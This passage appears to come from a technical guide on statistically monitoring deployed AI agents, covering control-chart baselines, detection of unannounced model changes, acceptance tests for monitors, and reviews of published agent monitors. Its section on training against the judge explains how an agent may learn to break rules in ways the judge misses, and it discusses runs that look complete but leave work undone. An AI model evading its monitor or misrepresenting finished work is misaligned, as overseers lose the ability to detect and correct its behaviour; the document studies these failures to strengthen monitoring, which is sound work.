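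Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does (2019) show how much depends on finding the cause in *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance*. They started charts from 200 reference samples of five values each and re-estimated the limits after each of 1,800 further samples. From time to time the process shifted and stayed shifted until the chart gave an alarm. In one version, the operator could tell real alarms from false ones and removed all the data since the shift began. In the other, the operator left out only the samples that had triggered alarms. The table gives the average number of samples until a false alarm once updating had finished.

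| Chart | Small, rare shifts: cause found | Small, rare shifts: cause not found | Large, frequent shifts: cause found | Large, frequent shifts: cause not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | 371 | 208 | 371 | 371 |
| CUSUM | 344 | 226 | 344 | 219 |
| EWMA | 344 | 205 | 343 | 44 |

The small shifts were half a standard deviation and the large ones were three. The Shewhart chart detected the large shifts almost at once, so few bad samples got into its baseline. The EWMA chart responded more slowly, let many bad samples into its baseline, and ended up with a false alarm every 44 samples.

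An approval is therefore worth little if the approver only confirms that the new level looks steady. Before a reset, the approver should record what caused the change, when it began, which data to leave out, and why the new behaviour is acceptable. If nobody can tell when the change began, Huberts and colleagues' results suggest that it is usually better not to update at all.

Approval can also fail when small changes add up. The ageing memory store moves the average by only 0.6 standard deviations a month, but someone who approves a reset every month because each step looks small will have accepted a shift of 3.6 standard deviations after six months. The company will then in effect have a moving baseline, despite the approvals. To prevent this, it should keep the first reference permanently and show the total change since then at every review. It also needs a limit that no reset can move,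 such as its tolerance of 0.5% for runs that go outside instructions.

### Opening a new baseline after a planned change

When the company itself changes the model, prompt or tools, it knows the date of the change and can compare the two versions directly. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes treating a model update like an update to any other software a product relies on. The company writes down what must remain true, groups the test tasks by type of risk, and holds back the update if any group misses its threshold. In the paper's example for a coding assistant, more than 95% of database tasks must pass, all structured output must be in the correct format, and there must be no security violations.

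Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand on seven Claude models with 25 prompts. Database and login functions stayed stable from model to model, while tasks with structured output often got worse, which an overall average could have hidden. However, they ran each prompt only three to five times and chose the thresholds by intuition. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day, under the same model name. They take this as a sign of an unannounced change, but chance could also explain it, since a task that succeeds 80% of the time will pass three runs in a row about half the time.

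For the support company, a fuller procedure could look like this:

1. Before seeing any results, write down the measures, the largest difference that would be tolerable, and the results that would stop the release.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same probe set over the same days, in random order, with the same tools and judge.
3. For each task, subtract the old version's average from the new version's, and test whether these differences average zero.
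4. Repeat the test for each group of tasks, and read the traces where the two versions differ most.
5. If the new version passes, give it a random share of live tasks, because a model may recognise the probe set as a test.
6. On the day of the full switch, close the old baseline and open a new one.
7. Keep the old baseline, the old settings and all the probe answers.

The test in step 3 divides the average difference by its standard error:

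$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of tasks and *s*<sub>d</sub> is the standard deviation of their differences. If 100 tasks show an average rise of 0.4 tool calls, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 0.15 and *t* is 2.7. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. Pairing the tasks matters a great deal. If tasks differ from one another with a standard deviation of 3 calls, comparing the two overall averages without pairing would have a standard error of 0.42, and the same rise would look like noise.

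For yes-or-no results, the company can count the tasks on which the versions disagree. Suppose each version attempts 200 refund tasks once. On ten tasks only the new version breaks a rule, and on two only the old one does. If the versions were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Testing several groups of tasks requires a stricter standard, as charting several measures does.

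A test can miss a real difference between the versions if the probe set is too small. The company can therefore keep the old baseline only if the whole confidence interval lies within the difference it decided to tolerate. In the example, the 95% interval for the rise runs from 0.1 to 0.7 calls, so the company would need a new baseline if it had set its tolerance at 0.3.

The new baseline has no data of its own at first, so the company can use a self-starting chart with the old baseline's spread. The company should avoid changing the model and the prompt on the same day. If it must change both, it can run all four combinations of old and new model and prompt on the probe set to find out which change had which effect.

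### Detecting changes that a provider does not announce

A company that rents its model may not know that anything has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 went undetected for weeks and, at their worst, degraded the answers to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Running a full behavioural probe set every hour to catch such events would be expensive. Several recent methods instead use very short requests whose answers are sensitive to almost any change in the model.

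The most sensitive method uses probabilities instead of words. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some providers return the logarithms of the largest ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token, and record these values. The values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the method averages them over many requests and compares the averages from two periods. It tests whether a difference is real by shuffling the requests between the periods, much like the shuffling test for stability described earlier. In tests on 290 altered versions of five small open models, the method could detect as little as one step of additional training.

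Most services do not return these probabilities. The method in the 2026 paper therefore looks for prompts on which the model gives two next tokens almost exactly equal probability. At temperature 0, a small change in the model breaks the tie, and an answer that used to vary becomes constant. The method finds such prompts by sending random short inputs three times each and keeping any input whose answers differ. It then stores 50 answers to each of five prompts and later compares three new answers per prompt with the stored ones.

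*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of a reseller secretly substituting a cheaper model. The method repeatedly asks a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the distribution of choices serves as a fingerprint. An audit compares 250 answers to five such questions with a stored fingerprint from a trusted source. The audit can also suggest which model the reseller is using instead and estimate the share of requests sent to it.

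| Method | What it needs | Cost | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | Probabilities of likely tokens, available from 23% of endpoints | $0.14 a year with hourly checks | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints in just over four months |
| Near-tied prompts | Text answers; suitable prompts found on 78% of endpoints | $2.20 a year with hourly checks | 8 lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days |
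| Choice fingerprints | Text answers and a trusted reference | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | High detection rates across 240 substitutions among 16 models |

An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. The yearly costs assume the prices of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

The field results suggest 0.86 changes per endpoint per year with the first method and about 2.4 with the second. Neither figure applies directly to the support company, because the second study chose cheap endpoints and 34 of the 37 changes in the first affected models with openly published weights. The first study found no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years of tracking OpenAI's 19 endpoints. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a rate of up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year.

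Few of these changes have outside confirmation. One of the eight matches an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a provider that had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one. When the researchers behind the first method asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

The log-probability study compared each day with the day before and reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level. This works for abrupt updates, but it might miss a provider moving traffic to a new version over several weeks. The methods that use near-tied prompts and fingerprints compare against a fixed stored reference, so they would eventually detect a gradual switch.

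All three methods can also react to changes that make no difference to customers, such as new server hardware. Miao and colleagues found that some models failed the audit after only a change of settings. At the paper's 5% significance level, a daily audit would give a false alarm about once every 20 days, so a company that checks daily should require stronger evidence.

An alarm from one of these methods should therefore prompt the company to run its behavioural probe set, not to reset the baseline automatically. The old version is usually unavailable by then, so the company needs its stored probe answers for comparison. The current judge should score the old and new answers together, so that a change in the judge does not look like a change in the agent. The method in *You've Changed*, a 2025 paper on detecting model changes from ordinary generated text, cannot establish why an application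 started to behave differently, but developers can use it to decide whether to look at the model first.

### How responses to alarms change later data

When the company acts on an alarm, it may change the process it is measuring. If it responds by requiring human approval for refunds, violations will probably fall because people block them, so data from those days does not belong in a baseline for the agent working alone.

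Extra scrutiny can instead raise the figures. The support agent breaks its instructions in about 2.5 runs a day, and the judge catches two of them. If people respond to an alarm by reading all 500 runs, confirmed violations rise by 25% even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. The company should log how many runs people read and how they chose them, and chart only the violations found by the usual procedure.

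A false alarm can also make a useless repair look effective. The day after an unusually high value is likely to be ordinary whatever the company does, so a prompt edit made in between will seem to have worked. Comparing the old and new prompts on the probe set avoids this mistake. Repeated small corrections can also make the agent less stable. If someone responded to every daily deviation with an edit that moved the average equally far in the opposite direction, each day's value would include its own random deviation minus the previous day's. This would double the variance and raise the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.71 tool calls.

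The problem is worse when the company uses the monitored measure to improve the agent. AWS describes drift detection as a signal of when agents need retraining or reconfiguration. That is reasonable, but the measure may mean something different after the change. Suppose the company trains the agent to produce fewer runs that the judge flags, and the share of flagged runs falls from 2% to 1%. There are at least two possible explanations for the fall.

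| Situation | True violation rate | Judge's catch rate | Judge's false-flag rate | Flagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5% | 80% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| The agent breaks fewer rules | 0.25% | 80% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| The agent breaks rules in ways the judge misses | 0.5% | 40% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

When an agent is trained against the judge that monitors it, the flagged share can fall because the agent misbehaves less or because the judge misses more of its misbehaviour. The chart looks the same in both cases. The second can happen without any intent to deceive, because training rewards whatever lowers the number of flags. Correcting the flagged share with the judge's old error rates would not help, because those rates have changed too.

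Choosing between prompts produces a milder version of the same effect. Suppose the company tests ten prompts on 500 runs each and keeps the one with the fewest flags. If all ten have a true rate of 2%, the winner will still show about 1.1% on average, because it was the luckiest. A baseline taken from that test would make the agent seem to get worse as soon as it went live, so the new baseline has to come from fresh runs.

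To find out whether training reduced violations, the company needs a measure that was not used in the training. The most direct option is to have people read a random sample of runs, but even 5,000 runs, which would take more than 400 hours to read, would contain only about 25 violations at a rate of 0.5% and 12 or 13 at 0.25%. A separate probe set of situations in which the agent is more likely to break its rules needs far fewer runs, but it remains an independent measure only if nobody uses its results to train the agent or choose a prompt.

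## Testing the finished monitor

The support company now has a measure, a baseline and limits, and has checked each one separately. Together they can still fail, for instance if the logging drops runs that crash. An acceptance test tries out the whole monitor before anyone relies on it:

1. Freeze the measure, the judge and the limits, and write down which results would count as failure.
2. Run the monitor on held-back runs, which played no part in setting the limits, and count the false alarms.
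3. Insert known faults of several sizes and measure how long the monitor takes to detect them.
4. Have people read a sample of the runs that raised no alarm.

If the monitor fails and the company adjusts it based on the results, the held-back runs have influenced the new limits, so the next test needs fresh runs.

### False alarms on held-back runs

Suppose the company sets limits for the daily average of tool calls from days 1 to 60 and holds back days 61 to 90 for testing. At the intended rate of 0.27% a day, it should expect 0.08 false alarms in those 30 days. Seeing none therefore shows only that the rate is below about 10% a day, by the rule of three. Two alarms would strongly suggest that the limits are too narrow or the agent has changed, because correct limits produce two or more in 30 days only about 0.3% of the time.

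Limits on individual runs are much easier to check. If a limit is expected to flag one ordinary run in 370, then 15,000 held-back runs should produce about 41 alarms, give or take 13, and a count of 80 would be a clear failure.

If the company created thousands of artificial days by drawing 500 held-back runs for each, it would remove the differences between days and underestimate the false-alarm rate.

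The test also has to build its points in the same way as the live monitor. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, show how much this matters. Their monitor converts an agent's written reasoning in each run into a list of 128 numbers. For the riskiest agents, it averages 500 approved runs into a reference and measures how far the average of the latest 100 runs has moved away from it. A common way to set the threshold is to split the 500 approved runs in half and compare the halves. But the chance variation in a comparison depends on both sample sizes:

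$$\tfrac{1}{250}+\tfrac{1}{250} = 0.008 \qquad\text{but}\qquad \tfrac{1}{500}+\tfrac{1}{100} = 0.012$$

An unchanged agent's typical score is therefore about 1.5 times as large in live use as in the calibration. In their simulation, a threshold meant to flag 5% of unchanged agents flagged about 90% of those in the riskiest class. To correct this, they draw samples of 500 and 100 from the approved runs, compare them, repeat this 1,000 times, and set the threshold from the results. The support company would make a similar mistake if it tested its limits on days with 500 runs and then used them on Sundays with 100.

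### Inserting known faults

The company can insert a fault by changing the numbers, for example by adding one tool call to every daily average from day 70 on. This takes little effort but tests only the chart. The company can also run the agent in a copy of its environment with a faulty prompt or a broken tool, then mix those runs into the held-back ones. This also tests the logging and the judge, and would have shown that the ordering agent's gate was passing conversations with confirmed defects.

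The table gives the delays to expect from a three-sigma chart of daily tool calls when the true average is 6.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5. If the test produces very different figures, some part of the monitor is not working as intended.

| Inserted fault | Average delay | Rise in tool calls by then | Chance of an alarm within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise of 0.5 calls | 44 days | 0.5 | 28% |
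| Sudden rise of 1 call | 6 days | 1.0 | 91% |
| Sudden rise of 1.5 calls | 2 days | 1.5 | Almost 100% |
| Gradual rise of 0.05 calls a day | 18 days | 0.9 | 23% |
| Gradual rise of 0.01 calls a day | 58 days | 0.6 | 4% |

With no fault, the chance of an alarm within two weeks is also about 4%, so a two-week test cannot distinguish the slowest drift from no fault.

The test should include small faults because they can do more harm than large ones before anybody notices. If the support agent's real violations double from 2.5 to 5 a day, the chart of flagged runs takes about 53 days to give an alarm, after about 130 extra violations. If they rise tenfold, the alarm comes after about a day and about 24 extra violations.

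Measuring the monitor's detection delay requires repeated insertions of each fault. On a three-sigma chart, the standard deviation of the delay for a small sudden shift is about equal to its mean, so 100 insertions give the mean to within about 10%.

### Faults that begin long after monitoring starts

Many tests insert the fault on the first day of monitoring, which can make a chart look much better than it is. Take a chart that plots the average of all days since monitoring began and gives an alarm when that average is three standard errors from the baseline. If a rise of one standard deviation is there from day 1, the expected average crosses the limit after nine days. If the rise begins after *m* ordinary days, the old days dilute it, and the crossing comes after *j* more days, where

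$$\frac{j}{\sqrt{m+j}} = 3$$

After 200 ordinary days, *j* is 47. The betting methods described earlier are also slower to detect late faults, while self-starting charts detect late faults better than early ones. The company should therefore test faults with several starting dates and give most weight to the late ones, because an agent that runs for a year spends most of that year well past its first weeks.

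When a fault starts late in a trial, the chart may raise a false alarm before it. On a chart that averages 370 days between false alarms, about 42% of trials will have a false alarm within the first 200 days. Counting those as detections would overstate the chart's performance. The tester should restart the chart after each false alarm, as the operator would, and measure the detection delay from the start of the fault.

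### Reading runs that raised no alarm

Inserted faults test the monitor only on problems that somebody thought of. To look for others, people have to read ordinary runs that the monitor passed, much as they did when auditing the reference runs. Mixing in some flagged runs and hiding which are which helps keep readers from expecting every unflagged run to be fine.

A small sample of unflagged runs gives only a rough estimate of how much the monitor misses. Suppose that in a month the judge flags 300 of 15,000 runs and people confirm 60 violations among them. They then read 300 of the 14,700 unflagged runs and find one more. At that rate, the unflagged runs would contain 49 violations, and the judge would have caught 55% of the total. But finding one in 300 is compatible with about 1 to 271 missed violations, so the catch rate could be between 18% and 98%.

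If the judge scores runs as well as flagging them, readers can concentrate on the unflagged runs that scored highest. Suppose the judge missed 15 violations, and 12 of them are among the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged runs. Reading 150 of those 1,000 would find 1.8 violations on average, compared with 0.3 from reading 300 runs chosen at random. The company still needs to read some runs at random, because violations of a kind the judge can't detect will get low scores.

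### False alarms across a thousand agents

A false-alarm rate that suits one agent becomes a burden across many. With 1,000 agents and six measures each, a company has 6,000 daily charts:

$$1{,}000 \times 6 \times 0.0027 \approx 16 \text{ false alarms a day}$$

Checking the false alarms at half an hour each would take up one person's whole working day. Widening every chart's limits to about 3.8 standard deviations would cut them to one a day, but the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation would grow from 44 days to almost a year.

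False-discovery control takes a different approach. It limits the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of the chance of a false alarm on each chart. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the company calculates a p-value for each chart, the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *i* for which

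$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

The procedure then flags the first *i* charts for investigation. With *q* = 0.1, at most a tenth of the alarms should be false on average. When nothing is wrong, the procedure gives an alarm on no more than one day in ten. If only one agent has a fault, its p-value must be below 1 in 60,000 to raise an alarm, which takes a deviation of about 4.3 standard deviations. If 20 charts show strong signals together, their p-values only need to be below 1 in 3,000.

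The main obstacle is estimating such small p-values accurately. Sixty reference days are too few to show how extreme a 1-in-60,000 day would be, so the p-value depends entirely on the assumption that the data are normally distributed. Using ranks avoids that assumption, but the smallest possible p-value with 60 reference days is 1 in 61. False-discovery control therefore works best for measures taken on individual runs, where reference samples are large. The basic procedure also assumes that the charts are independent or tend to rise and fall together. If a provider updates the model behind all 1,000 agents, hundreds of alarms may share one cause, so the company should group alarms by model, tool and judge before anyone investigates them individually.

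If there are still too many alarms to investigate, a sensible approach is to rank them by the chance that each is real multiplied by the damage a day's delay would do. An alarm with a 20% chance of being real on an agent that could lose $5,000 a day then comes before one with a 90% chance on an agent that could lose $100. Google Cloud gives each finding of its agent monitor a confidence score between 0 and 1, which could be used as the chance that the alarm is real if the score is accurate. The team can test this by checking whether about nine in ten findings scored 0.9 turn out to be real. It should also investigate a few low-ranked alarms chosen at random, to find out whether the ranking puts real problems too low.

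### How researchers have tested agent monitors

Published agent monitors get their baselines in different ways. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent's behaviour with a baseline for the goal it is pursuing. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) chooses settings during a "quiet period" of normal operation, then updates the baseline from a moving window. Narayanan and Nagaraj use their approved runs and require people to have judged at least 10% of them acceptable. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses a language model, rather than past runs, to work out from the user's instruction what the agent should do. Fixed formulas then add up the agent's departures from that as the run goes on.

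| Monitor | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MI9 | 1,000 synthetic scenarios, with traces written by a language model | High detection and a low false-alarm rate, in the paper's own summary |
| Shukla | Simulated event streams with four kinds of inserted anomaly, repeated ten times | For drift away from the goal, a delay of 5.6 seconds against 12.3 with fixed limits, and 0.9% false alarms against 4.5% |
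| Narayanan and Nagaraj | One simulation of 17 agents, with random vectors in place of real reasoning | 10 unchanged agents within bounds, 7 altered agents flagged |
| He and colleagues | 248 constructed runs: 80 ordinary, 81 that drift off the task, 87 that look consistent but leave work undone or carry on after finishing | With the two larger models, an F1 score above 93% on drift, and at least 95.8% of ordinary runs unflagged |

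(The F1 score combines the share of bad runs caught with the share of alarms that were right.)

In Narayanan and Nagaraj's graph-based study, the monitor perfectly separated altered agents from unchanged ones, but the test was easy. The altered agents scored between 3.3 and 8.3 times the threshold, so the study doesn't show how the monitor handles small changes. The monitor raised no false alarms on the ten unchanged agents, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 26%.

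Shukla's low false-alarm rate rises to 7.5% of normal points when the monitor is set to catch 95% of anomalies of all kinds. The reported delays are also hard to reconcile. The monitor detects goal drift 6.7 seconds sooner than fixed limits do, yet the paper puts the improvement across all anomaly types at 2.3 to 3.9 seconds. The monitor's thresholds move a quarter of the way to each new value, so eight points after a lasting shift, only about a tenth of the gap remains. If the monitor doesn't detect the shift almost at once, it will miss it. Shukla also collected 8,400 events from a real assistant, which two people labelled with good agreement, but the figures in the table come from the simulations.

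He and colleagues ran the most demanding of these tests, because every step in their bad runs looks reasonable by itself. Measures that judged single steps did poorly, with an AUROC of 0.73 at best. A monitor that leaves 95.8% of ordinary runs unflagged could still raise 21 false alarms a day for an agent with 500 runs. If 1% of runs drifted and the monitor caught 95% of them, fewer than one alarm in five would be right. The F1 score looks much better than that because about half the runs in each comparison were bad. On runs that only looked consistent, the median F1 score was 18.2%, although it reached 98.4% for desktop tasks, where the environment usually shows when a task is finished. He and colleagues also adapted a rival monitor that would have looked good without a false-alarm rate, because it caught many of these deceptive runs, but it left only 3.4% of ordinary runs unflagged.

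Tests on invented drift can show that the software works and which method reacts faster to a given change, but not how often real traffic will cause false alarms or whether real faults resemble the invented ones. The people who invent the drift have usually also chosen the measure, so they tend to insert changes that it can detect. The same caution applies to Helm and colleagues' simulated learning agents.

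*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a monitor for coding assistants that compares each user prompt with sentences describing good and bad behaviour. Its AUROC was 0.92 on 100 invented prompts, which were also used to set its thresholds, and 0.83 on held-out prompts from real sessions, which a separate judge model labelled. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, catching 80% of bad prompts would mean wrongly flagging about 13% of good prompts in the first test and 31% in the second. In real use, automatic system messages, which the invented prompts did not include, also set off false alarms because they contained technical words. Wang estimates that filtering them out removed 80% of false alarms in his own sessions.

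### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google has offered a commercial monitor to selected customers since September 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, fast statistical models first pick out unusual sessions, a language model then assesses those sessions and returns a verdict, and a third layer examines individual tool calls. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time until it has listed the whole catalogue. No step fails or breaks an explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual.

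Using two stages keeps costs down and can greatly reduce false alarms. If the first stage selects 5% of ordinary sessions and the language model wrongly flags 5% of those, only 0.25% of ordinary sessions raise an alarm. But each stage also misses some bad sessions. If the first stage selects 90% of bad sessions and the language model flags 85% of those, the system catches 76.5%, and a better language model cannot catch the 10% that the first stage misses. An operator can estimate how many bad sessions the first stage misses by also sending a random sample of unselected sessions to the language model and having people read some of them.

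Google Cloud gives no error rates in its overview and does not explain how the first stage learns what is usual. Some figures exist for one detector, which looks for sessions that run up costs by wasting tokens. *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in Google's tests on simulated reviews of legal documents, adding this detector raised the share of deliberate misuse caught from 29% to 76%. It caused no additional false alarms on demanding but legitimate work, but customers cannot work out how many to expect without knowing how many the system already produced. Google plans to let customers test their own rules on past traffic, which would at least give them a false-alarm rate for that traffic.

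### The baseline record

An outsider, such as an auditor or a new team member, should be able to judge a baseline from one page. The example below uses the 60 days of tool calls from the stability tests, but the dates are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Average tool calls per run, one value a day, counted from traces |
| Source | Full production; one model version, prompt and set of tools throughout |
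| Dates | Reference period 1 June to 30 July 2026; held-back period 31 July to 29 August |
| Exclusions | 12 June: order lookup failed, since repaired. 11 July: unusually high, no cause found, kept |
| Estimator | Mean (6.03) and standard deviation (0.55) of 59 daily values |
| Limits | 4.1 and 7.9; multiplier of 3.45, for a 90% chance of averaging at least 370 days between false alarms |
| False alarms in testing | None in 30 held-back days, so the daily rate is below about 10% |
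| Tested detection ability | Sudden rise of 2 calls: 2 days on average. Rise of 1 call: 19 days. Rise of 0.5 calls: about six months |
| Owner | A named person who can pause the agent and approve a new baseline |
| Expiry | Any change of model, prompt, tools or permissions; two unexplained alarms within 60 days; otherwise 30 November 2026 |

Richard and colleagues recommend expiry conditions and a named owner for uncertainty that testing cannot remove. Narayanan and Nagaraj are stricter about new model versions and would suspend the agent at once, discard its baseline and readmit it only after a full new validation, with no exceptions for the two riskier classes. That may suit a bank's trading agent, but the support company could keep its agent running under human approval while it compares the old and new versions on its probe set.

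The record also makes the monitor's gaps easy to find. An auditor worried about refunds without an order lookup can see from the first row that this chart does not measure them. If the fault changed the average number of tool calls per run by only half a call, the chart would take about six months to reveal it, and the baseline would have expired by then.
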